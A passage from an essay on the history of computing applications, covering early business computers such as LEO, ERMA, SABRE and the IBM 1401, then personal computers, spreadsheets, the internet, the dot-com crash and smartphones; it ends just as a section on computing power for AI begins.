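*A New History of Modern Computing* organises its chapters around what the computer became: a scientific tool, a data processing device, a real-time control system, a communications platform and so on. These roles overlap, and none of them ends. Individual uses don't fit neatly into periods either. Within about five years, the ENIAC had run early weather predictions and simulations of supersonic airflow, decades before most scientists had a computer. It spent only about 15 per cent of its working time on the artillery tables that had justified building it.

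Bell's classes have the same weakness. He dates the first truly personal computer to 1962, when the LINC gave a single laboratory researcher a keyboard, a screen and a filing system. Someone else could as reasonably choose the Altair kit of 1975 or the home computers of 1977. He separates home and personal computers from workstations only by whether a person or an organisation bought them. Because the classes can be defined and dated so freely, the claim that a new one appears "about every decade" is hard to refute.

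Chance would also produce some bunching. If important new uses appeared at random, on average one every five years, a third of the gaps between them would be shorter than two years and about one in seven would be longer than ten. A historian could see waves in that pattern. Five waves in seventy years are too few to tell whether the bunching is more than chance, and better statistical methods would not help, because there is only one history of computing to study.

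Forecasts are better evidence because they are made before the outcome is known. The Deep Blue team published its planning figure two years before the match it hoped to win, and the figure held up reasonably well. Bell made several forecasts in 2008. He expected phones to become the personal computer of most of the roughly four billion people without a PC, which was right in broad terms and not obvious when many phones still had number pads. He also thought the One Laptop Per Child project, which aimed for a $100 computer and delivered one for $188, might disrupt the market, but it started no lasting class of computer. He expected dust-sized wireless sensors to form a class numbering in the trillions, and they have not appeared in those numbers. Chips were cheap enough for all three, but phones also had networks, shops and monthly contracts to support them, and billions of people already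 wanted one for making calls.

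## What did businesses first use computers for?

Companies that bought computers in the 1950s already had much of what they needed to run them, because their offices had been mechanising paperwork since the 1880s. The first business uses of computers grew directly out of that work.

Before then, bookkeeping meant adding long columns of handwritten figures. Nordhaus quotes John Coleman, a president of the adding-machine maker Burroughs, as saying that this "was not an occupation for the flagging spirit or the wandering mind". The adding machine in the Burroughs test made the work six times as fast, but a clerk still had to key in each figure every time the office used it.

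Punched cards removed much of that repetition. A clerk recorded something once, as holes in a card, and machines could then read it as often as needed. In a government test in 1889, Herman Hollerith's tabulator processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, about one every two seconds. The US census used it the following year. That machine could only count, but later ones could add, subtract and print, and by 1950 many large firms kept their customer, stock and employee records on punched cards.

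This explains why payroll, billing, accounts and stock control came first. The volumes were large, the records were already in a form that a machine could read, and the rules were already written down. A payroll clerk at the British caterer J. Lyons & Co. had to work out overtime, holiday and sick pay, tax, National Insurance, pension contributions and loan repayments. The work was complicated, but the clerk followed the same steps for every employee every week, so a programmer could turn them into instructions for a computer. Deciding which customers deserved credit was much harder to program because it depended so much on judgement.

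Businesses came to computers after scientists did. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, attributes the delay to a shortage of people who understood both office paperwork and electronics. The physicists and engineers who wanted difficult calculations, by contrast, could also see how to build a machine to do them. IBM sold card machines to offices throughout the 1930s and 1940s, yet until about 1951 it put most of its research into mechanical and electromechanical equipment. Two of the earliest business systems came about because a customer got tired of waiting for manufacturers.

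### Payroll at a teashop company

Lyons baked cakes and ran more than 250 teashops and restaurants. It employed 5,000 clerks to process its millions of small daily transactions, according to LEO Computers Society's *History*. Since 1932 it had also run an office for improving clerical procedures. In 1947 it sent two managers to the United States to look for new methods. They found little worth copying in American offices, as Land recounts in *The story of LEO*, but they came across the first electronic computers.

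Lyons gave Cambridge University money towards its EDSAC computer in return for permission to copy parts of the design. It spent 1948 looking for a contractor, found none and built the machine itself. LEO, the Lyons Electronic Office, had twice EDSAC's memory and, more usefully for an office, separate channels for reading cards and paper tape and for printing results.

LEO I's first business job was to calculate the value of a week's output of bread and cakes. Our Computer Heritage's *LEO I delivery list* (2024) dates this to 5 September 1951, but a Lyons memo gives 30 November as the date of the first successful operational run. The September run may have been a trial.

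Payroll took two years longer because LEO had to be reliable enough for the job. A late cake valuation was a nuisance, but Lyons paid most of its staff weekly in cash, and they would not have waited for their wages while an engineer looked for a faulty valve. The payroll program passed a trial in January 1953, but Lyons did not trust LEO with the regular job until that December. Lyons also had to invent a method for turning office procedures into programs. David Caminer, who had run the procedures office, led that work.

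An experienced clerk took eight minutes to work out one employee's pay, and the LEO computer took 1.5 seconds. These figures match The Shields Daily News' *Electronic Brain Does Work of 300* (1954), which reported that LEO did the wages of 1,700 bakery workers in just over 40 minutes instead of 225 working hours. But recording the data could take much longer than the calculation. According to the Centre for Computing History's *LEO Loading*, the data for the weekly ice cream statistics, which covered 35,000 dealers, took 140 hours to record, and the statistics then took two and a half hours to calculate.

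The savings in wages were also small compared with the gains in speed. Gregory (1955), in *L1 Payroll*, estimated that putting all 21,000 employees on LEO would save the work of 59 clerks. Hemy (1955), in *L1*, proposed charging sixpence per employee for the service, or £525 a week for the whole staff. At that price, Lyons would break even if the 59 clerks each cost it about £8 18s a week, an ordinary British wage at the time.

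Lyons wanted to do more than cut clerical costs. Land recalls that the company considered an application worthwhile only if it improved the business process, and managers often got reports on the same day as the activity they described. American firms found similar benefits. General Electric bought a Univac in 1954 for $1.2 million, which did not include programming tools, according to Computerworld's *GE Appliance Park still an IT innovator*. The company first used it to run payroll for its washer and dryer department.

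Pontius (1956), in *Finance*, reported on the first General Electric department to use its new system for a year. The department's stock turnover rose from 12.6 to 18 times a year while production rose by 64 per cent, and its investment in stock reportedly fell by $2 million. The turnover and production figures imply that stock rose by about 15 per cent, so the $2 million was probably a saving against what the department would otherwise have needed. A saving of that size could matter far more to a manufacturer than a few clerks' wages.

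### Reading cheques at Bank of America

In 1950, Bank of America, then the largest bank in the world, was struggling to keep up with its paperwork. An experienced bookkeeper could post 245 accounts an hour, and the bank was gaining 23,000 cheque accounts a month. Banks were closing by 2 p.m. to finish the day's postings, according to *Banking automation* by the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Since equipment makers did not want to invest in an electronic system, the bank hired SRI to design one.

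SRI had to start by changing the cheques. Customers all used the same blank cheques, which did not identify the account, and the bank kept its accounts in alphabetical order, so each new customer disrupted the list. SRI persuaded the bank to number the accounts and print the numbers on the cheques.

A machine then had to read those numbers. Optical readers worked in the laboratory, but they made too many errors once banks had stamped and endorsed the cheques. SRI solved this by printing the numerals in ink that contained magnetic particles. As SRI's *ERMA and MICR, the Origin of Electronic Banking* explains, the reading head sensed only the magnetised ink, so a stamp on top made no difference. The head could also detect a second cheque stapled behind the first. After a demonstration in 1956, the American Bankers Association made magnetic ink its standard, and banks still use it.

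ERMA (Electronic Recording Machine, Accounting) therefore had to be fast, more at handling paper than at arithmetic. SRI's sorter could reliably handle 600 cheques a minute, including creased and torn ones. At the unveiling in 1955, TIME's *BANKING* column reported that the prototype and nine operators could keep 50,000 accounts and replace 50 workers.

The pilot contract allowed SRI up to $850,000 over four years, plus $25,000 for subcontractors. Most engineers put the eventual cost at around $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 28th*. General Electric then won a $30 million order for 36 production systems to handle two million accounts, or $15 an account, and installed the first in 1959. By 1966, twelve centres served all but 21 of the bank's 900 branches and processed more than 750 million cheques a year.

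In TIME's *BANKING* column in 1960, the bank's president, Clark Beise, estimated that automation saved 30 per cent of the cost of handling cheques. Americans had written 4 billion cheques in 1943 and were on course to write 14 billion in 1960. Beise said "I knew we could never get enough people to do the paper work", and by his account the bank could not have kept growing without ERMA.

### Airline seats in real time

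Businesses could process payroll and cheques in batches, but airlines needed to record each reservation immediately, because two agents in different cities might sell the same seat within a minute of each other. American Airlines' agents kept bookings on handwritten cards in a large rotating tray, and mistakes left some flights half empty and others oversold.

SABRE, the reservation system that IBM built with American Airlines, needed real-time response and a network. Agents used desk consoles that sent each request to a computer centre near New York through a system of telephone lines more than 10,400 miles long in total. According to IBM's *Sabre*, the engineers had one precedent, the US air defence system SAGE, which collected radar data over telephone lines and compared it with the positions of friendly aircraft. The armed forces had paid to solve much of the problem before an airline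 could have afforded to.

American Airlines and IBM tested SABRE in 1960, and it took over the airline's reservations in 1964. The system had two IBM 7090 mainframes and 1,500 terminals, cost almost $40 million and took 400 person-years of work, according to Sabre, the company that now runs it. It handled 84,000 telephone transactions a day, or about one a second. Spread over ten years at that volume, the development cost comes to about 13 cents a transaction, excluding running costs. IBM says the average time to process a reservation fell from 90 minutes to a few seconds.

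Only a large airline could justify spending so much on one application. IBM then built a reservation system it could sell to other airlines, so they no longer had to pay for all the development themselves.

### The 1401 and the compatible family

In the late 1950s there were only about a thousand computers in the world, by IBM's count, and most belonged to large corporations and government agencies. Punched-card accounting machines were still cheaper for ordinary office work, according to Columbia University's *The IBM 1401*. The 1401, which IBM announced in October 1959, made computers competitive with those machines on price. Its rent started at $2,500 a month, when comparably equipped computers cost $10,000. Three accounting machines and a calculator cost an office about as much as the 1401's starting rent, according to Computer History Museum's *IBM 1401 FactSheet*.

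The IBM 1401 was slower at arithmetic than the valve-based LEO II, which sold for £90,000 in 1958. It could add about 2,200 pairs of ten-digit numbers a second, while the LEO II could do about 2,900 additions. But the 1401's transistors made it smaller and more reliable than valve machines, and its printer produced 600 lines a minute. The magazine publisher Time-Life transferred subscriber records from 40 million cards to a few hundred magnetic tapes.

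The 1401 also needed people who could program it. Accounting-machine operators were used to instructing a machine by plugging cables into a board. IBM gave them software that represented the same wiring in symbols, so they could describe a report in familiar terms without learning to program from scratch. IBM took more than 5,200 orders in five weeks, more than it had forecast for the machine's entire life. By 1965 the 1401 and closely related models made up half of the world's computers.

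In 1960 IBM was making seven different computer models, some for scientists and some for offices, according to Campbell-Kelly, Aspray and colleagues. A customer that outgrew one model often had to rewrite its programs for the next. In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a $5 billion gamble that replaced these models with one family of compatible machines, from small to large.

Compatibility made it cheaper for firms to expand their use of computers. Bresnahan gives the example of a firm that starts with a program to track which customers owe it money and might later add one that helps decide how much credit to offer each of them. If the second program needs more storage or a faster processor, the firm can upgrade those parts and keep the first program. This made it much less risky to try new uses, but it also tied firms more closely to IBM.

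### When did a rented computer pay?

Payroll in 1960 makes a convenient example. Suppose a clerk costs $2 an hour and needs the eight minutes per employee that Lyons reported. With a computer, suppose someone still spends one minute per employee recording the week's hours. The computer then saves seven minutes a week, which is worth about $1.01 per employee per month. Suppose also that the people who run the machine cost $1,500 a month. The break-even point is

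number of employees = (monthly rent + $1,500) ÷ $1.01

The wages and staffing levels are assumed, round numbers. The rents are those given above, plus $6,500 for a typical 1401 with a useful set of attachments.

| Computer | Monthly rent | Break-even if payroll bears the whole cost | Break-even if payroll bears a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable older computer | $10,000 | 11,400 employees | 2,800 employees |
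| Typical 1401 | $6,500 | 7,900 employees | 2,000 employees |
| Entry-level 1401 | $2,500 | 4,000 employees | 1,000 employees |

The last column is the more realistic one. The 1401 could read 800 cards a minute and print about 230 cheques a minute. With one card per employee, reading the cards and printing the cheques for 7,900 employees would take less than an hour a week. The basic rent covered 176 hours a month, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM Rental Practice*. A firm that rented a computer for payroll could therefore use most of those hours for billing or stock control at little extra cost.

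The sum is more complicated for the many firms that were replacing punched-card machines rather than clerks working by hand. They had less labour to save, but they could also stop paying rent on the old equipment. Converting to a computer was also expensive. TIME reported that Republic National Bank of Dallas spent $6,500 on training, $10,444 on raising a floor and $60,000 on extra equipment before it could use a computer that rented for $16,000 a month. Programming cost still more. A bill of that size, even without programming, would add about 1,300 employees to the break-even points in the first column if spread over five years.

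### Smaller machines for laboratories and factories

A payroll department could share a mainframe, but a scientist running an experiment often needed a computer in the same room, ready to respond whenever an instrument produced a reading. The Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-8, introduced in 1965, made this affordable for many laboratories. It followed Bell's minimal path and cost about $18,000, less than three months' rent on a typical 1401. Factories used minicomputers to control equipment and test products, and laboratories connected them to their instruments.

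Complements such as software and support were easier to supply than in business computing. Bresnahan describes an industry in which technical people sold to technical people, and customers could write their own programs and connect their own equipment. Digital therefore needed far fewer salesmen and advisers than IBM. Smaller firms, which had no such technical staff, often bought from companies that sold another manufacturer's minicomputer with added software for a particular trade.

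*Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks* (Bresnahan and Yin, 2010) treats the minicomputer as a case of indirect entry, because the market that grew around its technical customers eventually produced competitors for the work mainframes did.

### What did people expect at the time?

Companies' refusals to build business computers are the best evidence that people underestimated business computing. Land remembers a widespread belief that computers would be confined to technical work. Lyons could not find a contractor to build its computer, Bank of America's usual suppliers turned it down, and IBM's planners expected fewer than 5,200 orders for the 1401. The planners of the bank's ERMA system came closer, but by 1966 the bank was processing nearly as many cheques as they had predicted for 1970.

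Early computers attracted plenty of enthusiasm. Haigh's *Chromium Plated Tabulator* describes how the 1940s press presented "giant electronic brains" as scientific curiosities. By 1954 a consultant was telling cost accountants that "electronic" had become a buzzword. Bresnahan notes that many people predicted computers would be useful for everything. That prediction was broadly right, but it was too general to help manufacturers decide what to build or managers decide which job to start with.

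Other forecasts were about jobs. The Shields Daily News called LEO a machine that "can almost think" and said it might eventually make thousands of clerical workers redundant. Such fears prompted the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to study 20 offices that had installed computers, with particular attention to older workers, in *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (1960). Mass unemployment among clerks did not follow in the early years, and American clerical employment kept growing through the 1970s. The forecasters could estimate reasonably well how many hours a computer would save on an existing task, but they gave less thought to the growing volume of paperwork and the new work of punching cards, writing programs and running the machines. TIME reported that the technicians often cost more than the clerks they were supposed to replace.

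In 1960, Beise hoped to abolish the paycheque by crediting wages directly to employees' bank accounts, starting with his own staff. His computers could already do the bookkeeping, but employers, employees and thousands of other banks also had to agree, so most American workers kept receiving paper cheques for decades.

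## How did personal computers, the internet and smartphones find new uses?

Until the mid-1970s, almost every computer belonged to an organisation that had usually decided what to use it for before ordering it. Personal computers, the internet and smartphones then brought computing to people with no such plan. In all three cases, the basic hardware worked long before most people had a reason to buy it.

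### A calculator chip that could be reprogrammed

The personal computer began in April 1969, when the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel, then a young maker of memory chips, for a set of twelve chips to run a desktop calculator. Intel's *Announcing a New Era of Integrated Electronics* explains that engineers at the time built each chip's logic into its physical layout, so every new product needed its own expensive designs. The Intel engineer Ted Hoff instead proposed four chips, including a general-purpose processor that would work as a calculator only because of the program it ran.

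Intel finished that chip, the 4004, in early 1971. By then the calculator market had collapsed, and Busicom wanted a lower price. Intel gave back the $60,000 Busicom had invested in its development, and in return got the right to sell the chip for anything except calculators.

The microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, made computing something individuals could afford, but most computer engineers thought it too weak for a real computer. IBM began developing a single-user machine in 1973 and built its processor from many chips. The machine weighed fifty pounds and started at $9,000, according to *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026).

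In 1975 a small company called MITS began selling hobbyists the Altair, a kit built around an Intel chip, and in 1977 Apple, Commodore and Radio Shack brought out finished machines for homes and classrooms. Microcomputer sales reached $1 billion by 1980, according to Living Computers' *IBM Personal Computer*. Many early buyers wanted to play games or learn to program. Judging by one publisher's sales, games were the first widely bought use of the personal computer. Dan Fylstra recalled in the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004) that his firm's chess game had sold 50,000 copies before its business program VisiCalc came out.

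### What did a spreadsheet do that a mainframe department could not?

VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet, gave businesses a reason to buy a personal computer. Dan Bricklin had the idea in the spring of 1978 as a student at Harvard Business School, where he had to project the finances of a company that was taking over another. Students did this on large sheets of ledger paper. If one monthly expense changed, they had to recalculate every figure that depended on it.

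A spreadsheet stores the calculation along with the numbers. Suppose one cell holds January's sales, the next calculates costs as 60 per cent of sales, and a third subtracts costs from sales to give the profit. The user types those two formulas once. If the user then changes sales from $1,000 to $1,200, the spreadsheet updates the profit from $400 to $480, along with every later figure that depends on it. Earlier financial software kept the program and the data strictly apart, according to *Bringing Design to Software*, so changing an assumption could require writing a new program.

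A mainframe could do a spreadsheet's arithmetic much faster than an Apple II, but a manager who wanted to change an assumption had to ask the data-processing department each time. *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (Levy, 1984) describes how the chief financial officer of the insurer Connecticut Mutual got tired of waiting for figures his experts had trouble producing. He took an Apple and a copy of VisiCalc home for the weekend and came back on Monday with the answer, and the experts learned VisiCalc the following week.

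Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati, told Levy that a job that used to take him 20 hours now took 15 minutes. A personal computer cost about $3,000 and VisiCalc less than $200. Assuming Jackson's time was worth $20 an hour, he saved $395 per job, and the equipment paid for itself on the ninth. He may have picked a flattering example. If his average saving was a fifth as large, he would have needed 41 jobs, or about one for each of his 40 to 50 clients.

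Spreadsheets also created new work because they made it easy to try another assumption. Bob Frankston, who programmed VisiCalc, noticed that people who would once have guessed now felt obliged to do the calculations. Some of the results were wrong, and Levy cites a Texas oil and gas company that fired several executives after a faulty spreadsheet model contributed to its losing millions of dollars on an acquisition.

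Spreadsheets also depended on other technology and on shops that could sell them. Apple had a good floppy disk drive, which let users save and reload their work reliably. Fylstra also cared about how computers were sold. Radio Shack's parent company controlled the distribution of its computers, while Apple sold through independent computer stores, which a small software publisher could supply. Frankston wrote VisiCalc on an older class of computer, a shared mainframe, working at night when time on it cost a dollar an hour.

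The spreadsheet program VisiCalc shipped in October 1979, eight years after the 4004 but only two after the Apple II. It sold about a million copies in its lifetime, according to *A Brief History of Spreadsheets*. By 1984, Levy expected Americans to buy more than a million spreadsheet programs in a single year.

Personal computers spread quickly partly because one person could start using one without permission. Bresnahan (2002), in *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge*, contrasts them with systems that run a whole organisation. Early users of those systems typically struggled for about five years to change their products and procedures before they benefited.

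### The IBM PC and the 640-kilobyte limit

Memory constrained early software more than speed did. A processor finds each item in memory by its numeric address. Home computers of the late 1970s mostly used addresses of 16 binary digits, which can distinguish 65,536 locations, or 64 kilobytes. The program, the system software, the contents of the screen and the user's data all had to fit in those 64 kilobytes.

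In his memoir *Implementing VisiCalc*, Frankston says he aimed for a machine with 16 kilobytes and ended up needing 32. To save memory, he left out on-screen help, which would have taken 2,000 bytes, and avoided error messages. A live graph would have needed too much code. VisiCalc's grid had 63 columns and 255 rows, or about 16,000 cells. If a user had filled them all, 64 kilobytes would have allowed about four bytes per cell, with nothing left for VisiCalc itself.

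The IBM PC, released in August 1981, could use more memory than the Apple II. Its Intel 8088 processor used 20-bit addresses, which reach one megabyte, and IBM left 640 kilobytes of that for applications. Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet released for the PC in 1983, used the extra memory for much larger sheets than an Apple II could hold and quickly outsold VisiCalc, according to Low End Mac's *VisiCalc and the Rise of the Apple II*.

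*The IBM PC, Part 1* calls this a forward-looking design, while Bell complained that the same processor held the PC back. Both judgements are reasonable, because they apply to different years. Few small computers had 640 kilobytes of memory in 1981. But that was only ten times the old limit, and at Bell's rate of improvement in chips, a tenfold increase takes about five years. Intel brought out a processor with 32-digit addresses in 1985, but customers already had many programs written for the old scheme. Ordinary PC programs began to use memory beyond the limit in large numbers only after Microsoft released Windows 3.0 in 1990.

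IBM had also departed from its usual practices to build the machine. An internal study found that parts bought through the company's normal channels would cost more than the computer's intended retail price. The team was therefore free to buy from outside suppliers, sell through ordinary shops and publish the technical details so that other firms could make software and accessories. The basic machine cost $1,565, or about $6,000 with peripherals, according to Carleton University's *IBM 5150 (Original PC)*.

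IBM's planners underestimated the PC, as they had the 1401. The PC team forecast a million sales in three years and headquarters cut the forecast to 200,000, but the team was right. But the PC's published design was easy to copy, and Microsoft was free to license the operating system to other manufacturers, having bought the rights to the underlying system for $50,000. By March 1983 more than 20 compatible or nearly compatible computers were on sale. Competition among their makers lowered prices and made the standard independent of IBM.

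Homes adopted computers more slowly than offices, and few households had as good a reason to own one as Jackson did. The share of American households with a computer rose from 8.2 per cent in 1984 to 22.9 per cent in 1993, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010). The bureau's later *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* reports that 59 per cent of the adults who used a computer at home in 1984 said they were learning how to use it.

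### How did a research network become a mass medium?

Email, the internet's most popular early use, was more than twenty years old by the time the public began paying for it. The Arpanet, a network funded by the US Defense Department, carried its first message in October 1969. Users could send email across it by 1971, and a 1973 study found that email made up three quarters of the traffic. But each site needed a minicomputer to handle messages and a leased line to carry them, which only universities, contractors and government laboratories could justify.

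To go online, a household would have needed a computer, a connection and something to connect to. Most had no computer. The connection ran through a modem, which turns data into sounds that an ordinary telephone line can carry. At 300 bits a second, a common speed around 1980, a 50-kilobyte photograph takes 22 minutes to arrive. At 28,800 bits a second, the speed of a good modem in 1995, it takes 14 seconds, which is short enough that people will wait for it.

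Tim Berners-Lee, a programmer at the physics laboratory CERN, supplied the missing software. He devised the World Wide Web so that researchers could follow links between documents on different computers. In April 1993 CERN made it free for anyone to use. That year a team at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that ran on ordinary PCs. It showed pictures and text on the same page, and users no longer had to learn typed commands.

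The last obstacle was a rule that barred most commercial traffic from the internet's main American backbone, which the US government's National Science Foundation ran. Private companies built their own links, and the foundation retired its backbone in April 1995. At the end of 1996 America Online, the largest service provider, replaced hourly charges with a flat $19.95 a month, so another hour online cost nothing extra.

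France's experience suggests that online services needed a cheap device to spread, but not necessarily a personal computer. From the early 1980s the state telephone company lent its customers small terminals called Minitels, and it had placed more than five million of them by the end of 1990. People used them to look up telephone numbers, book trains and chat with strangers. The company paid for the terminals because it expected to earn the money back from calls. But a Minitel could do little more than display text from a distant computer, while a PC could take on a new use whenever someone wrote the software.

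In the United States, the internet spread first through homes that already had a PC. In 1997, 36.6 per cent of households had a computer and 18.0 per cent had the internet, so about half of homes with a computer were online. By 2001, the figures were 56.3 and 50.4 per cent, or about nine in ten homes with a computer. Computer ownership also grew faster, rising by about two percentage points a year between 1989 and 1993 and by almost five between 1997 and 2001. Computers were getting cheaper too, so the internet does not explain all of this growth, but it gave households a better reason to buy a computer than most had in 1984.

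People online mostly communicated with each other, as Arpanet users had. *Funding the Computing Revolution's Third Wave*, a venture capitalist's essay from just after the stock-market crash of 2000, reports that more than 70 per cent of America Online's traffic was communication between people.

### Groceries, pet food and the dot-com crash

Investors expected the internet to change shopping just as quickly. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, first passed 1,000 in July 1995 and peaked at 5,049 on 10 March 2000. By 9 October 2002 it had fallen 78 per cent, to 1,114, and it did not regain its peak until 2015. American venture capital funds invested about $105 billion in 2000 and about $20 billion in 2003.

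Webvan, the best-known failure, began delivering groceries around San Francisco in 1999. It raised $375 million on the stock market that November and signed a $1 billion contract for 26 automated warehouses. It went bankrupt in July 2001 after losing more than $800 million.

Customers could order groceries well enough through a slow modem, so neither computing nor bandwidth was the problem. The venture capitalist's essay gives a simpler explanation, which is that Webvan paid people to pick the goods and drive them to customers' homes, work that supermarket shoppers do for free. Margins in the grocery business were already very thin. With many customers in each street, Webvan could have spread the cost of its warehouses and vans, but in August 2000 only 41.5 per cent of American households had internet access, and most of those had no wish to change how they bought groceries.

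The British supermarket Tesco shows how much the method mattered. It sold groceries online in the same years, but its staff picked the orders from the shelves of existing shops and customers paid £5 for delivery. Tesco reported a profit on the service by 2001. Instacart, founded in San Francisco in 2012, also used existing shops. By that time, pickers carried smartphones that could direct them to orders, far more customers were online, and many were willing to pay a fee, but Instacart still took ten years to make an annual profit.

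The essay was even more scornful of buying pet food online, because the bags are cheap and heavy. Pets.com had closed in November 2000, nine months after going public. Yet Chewy, founded in 2011 to sell much the same things, had sales of about $10 billion in 2022 and made its first annual profit. The essay was right that the business could not make a profit in 2000, but wrong to conclude that it never would.

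Telecommunications companies lost far more money than the online shops. Executives at WorldCom, which ran one of the largest internet networks, said traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, estimated it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold at the first rate but only eightfold at the second, so a company that built for the first would have had almost no use for most of its network. WorldCom and Global Crossing, which had laid optical fibre across oceans and continents, went bankrupt in 2002. Global Crossing owed $12.4 billion, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5 per cent of it for $250 million.

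The fibre stayed in the ground, much of it dark, meaning that nobody had yet attached the equipment to send light through it. The new owners could base their prices for capacity on what they had paid for the fibre rather than what it had cost to build. Google was among the companies that bought dark fibre in the following years. But the excess was mainly between cities and under the sea, and in 2000 only about 4 per cent of American households had a fast connection.

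### The Picturephone and the wait for cheap video

Video calls had needed such connections for thirty years. AT&T showed its Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a small screen, at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and began a commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970. A set cost $160 a month, including half an hour of calls, and each further minute cost 25 cents. AT&T had forecast a million sets by 1980, but it signed up a few hundred customers and ended the service during the 1970s.

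Bandwidth accounted for much of the Picturephone's price. In digital form, one Picturephone signal took about 6.3 million bits a second, the capacity of roughly 100 ordinary telephone calls. The service also suffered from what economists call a network effect. Bresnahan explains that one person can call another only if both have a telephone, and a Picturephone owner in Pittsburgh had almost nobody to call by video.

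When the internet telephone service Skype added video in 2006, a call needed only a few hundred thousand bits a second. Most of the picture of a person talking stays the same from one moment to the next, so one computer can send just the changes and the other can reconstruct the rest. This takes a lot of calculation, but home PCs were by then fast enough to do it. Cheaper computing had therefore reduced the bandwidth a video call needed, and flat-rate broadband provided that bandwidth at no extra charge per call.

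Demand for video calls is harder to judge. Many people in the 1970s seem not to have wanted callers to see them, and for years after Skype launched, most people still made their business calls by voice. Zoom, a video-meeting service, had about 10 million participants a day in December 2019 and 300 million in April 2020, after the pandemic closed offices. The technology barely changed in those four months, so part of the Picturephone's problem must have been that people didn't have a strong enough reason to use it.

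Recorded video depended more on broadband. A three-minute clip at 300,000 bits a second takes 16 minutes to download over the fastest telephone modem, but a connection of 1.5 million bits a second lets it play at once. YouTube opened in 2005, when millions of homes had such connections, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007. By 2021, 90 per cent of American households had a broadband subscription, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (2024).

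Fast connections also made a computer's location less important. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computers in its data centres for ten cents an hour. Owning a $1,000 computer costs about the same per hour by Nordhaus's method, but Amazon's customers could stop paying when they had finished. A new company could rent 100 machines for an hour for $10, where it would once have had to buy them. Frankston had rented his mainframe time in much the same way. Broadband and the web gave far more people access to rented computers, including people who used them unknowingly through websites.

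### From the Newton to the smartphone

Apple had tried to sell a pocket computer, the Newton, in 1993. It cost about $700 and had a touch screen that the owner wrote on with a stylus. Its software was supposed to turn ordinary handwriting into text, but it made so many mistakes that newspaper cartoonists mocked it. Apple ended the line in 1998.

The Newton lacked computing power, among other things, and reading handwriting is hard for a small, slow processor. Palm, a competitor, made the problem easier. Users of its 1996 PalmPilot learned a simplified alphabet in which most letters were a single stroke, which reduced the number of operations in the threshold formula. The PalmPilot had a slower processor than the Newton and cost $299, and Palm sold more than a million in about eighteen months. The device also copied its contents to and from a PC at the press of a button, so owners could do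 most of their typing on a full keyboard.

Early smartphones lacked a fast wireless connection. IBM's Simon, which went on sale in 1994, was a mobile phone with a touch screen, a calendar and email, but its battery lasted about an hour in use and IBM sold around 50,000 units. The first smartphones to sell widely, especially the BlackBerry, were made for email at work.

The Newton helped bring about the low-power processors later used in phones. Apple needed a processor for it that used very little electricity, and in 1990 it helped the British computer maker Acorn set up a company, ARM, to design one. Low power matters more in a phone than speed. The first iPhone's battery held about five watt-hours, enough to run a 25-watt laptop processor for 12 minutes or a half-watt phone chip for ten hours. Other firms licensed ARM's designs, and by 2006 production had reached two billion units a year,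 according to Bell. By the time Apple returned to pocket computers, sales of other companies' phones had paid for most of the development.

The iPhone went on sale in June 2007 for $499 with a two-year contract. Its screen sensed the electrical effect of a fingertip and could follow several fingers at once, so users could pinch a map to shrink it and type without a stylus. At first it ran on a slow data network, and Apple allowed no outside programs beyond web pages. The 2008 model used a faster network and cost $199 with a contract. In July 2008 Apple opened its App Store with about 500 programs. Developers could now reach every owner without having to persuade shops to stock their software, as Fylstra had to in 1979.

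Some of the most important uses surprised the people who built them. WhatsApp started in 2009 as a way for people to show friends whether they were free to talk. When phones began to show a notification for each change of status, users treated the notifications as messages, and the company rebuilt the product around messaging. Ride-hailing required both driver and passenger to have a map, a data connection, a means of payment and an accurate position. The position came from satellites that the US armed forces had launched for their own purposes. Until May 2000, the government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, enough to send a car to the wrong street. US rules on locating emergency callers then helped to put satellite receivers into phones.

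Some new uses did not need the newest hardware. M-Pesa, which the Kenyan network Safaricom launched in 2007, works by text message on the cheapest phones. Its designers had tested it as a way to repay small loans, but people in the trial used it to send money to each other, and that became the product. Kenya had few bank branches and many phones, so a payment service that needed little computing power was more useful there than in a country with many cash machines.

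Forecasters got the direction right more often than the details. The venture capitalist writing after the crash argued that phones would absorb pocket organisers because phones outnumbered organisers by about 100 to one, and they did. He was less accurate about who would benefit, expecting it to be Nokia and the other established phone makers.

### How long did each wave take?

The table shows how many years passed before about half of Americans had each technology, counting first from the earliest device and then from the product that made it attractive to ordinary buyers. The dates when about half had computers and the internet come from Census Bureau surveys. A Pew Research Center telephone survey found that 56 per cent of American adults had a smartphone in May 2013, up from 35 per cent two years earlier. The date of the first Arpanet message comes from a log kept at the University of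 California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

| Wave | Earliest device | Product that attracted ordinary buyers | About half of Americans | Lag from each | Sources for first and last dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | Intel 4004, 1971 | VisiCalc, 1979 | 2000 (51.0% of households) | 29 and 21 years | Intel; U.S. Census Bureau |
| Internet | Arpanet, 1969 | Mosaic browser, 1993 | 2001 (50.4% of households) | 32 and 8 years | UCLA log; U.S. Census Bureau |
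| Smartphones | IBM Simon, 1994 | iPhone, 2007 | 2013 (56% of adults) | 19 and 6 years | BellSouth, which sold the Simon; Pew |

The lag for each of these technologies depends so much on the starting point that a single figure means little. The shorter lags do fall from one wave to the next, but the smartphone had an advantage unrelated to the pace of invention. Most American adults already paid for a mobile phone and replaced it every two years or so, often with a discount from the network. A smartphone was simply their next phone, whereas a family buying its first computer in 1984 had to find the money, make room for a desk and work out what to use the computer for.

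## When did computing power become enough for AI?

Researchers had been writing AI programs since the 1950s, and for forty years the results mostly disappointed the people who paid for them. Hans Moravec (1998), the roboticist whose formula Nordhaus borrowed, blamed computers that were far too slow. He argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines.

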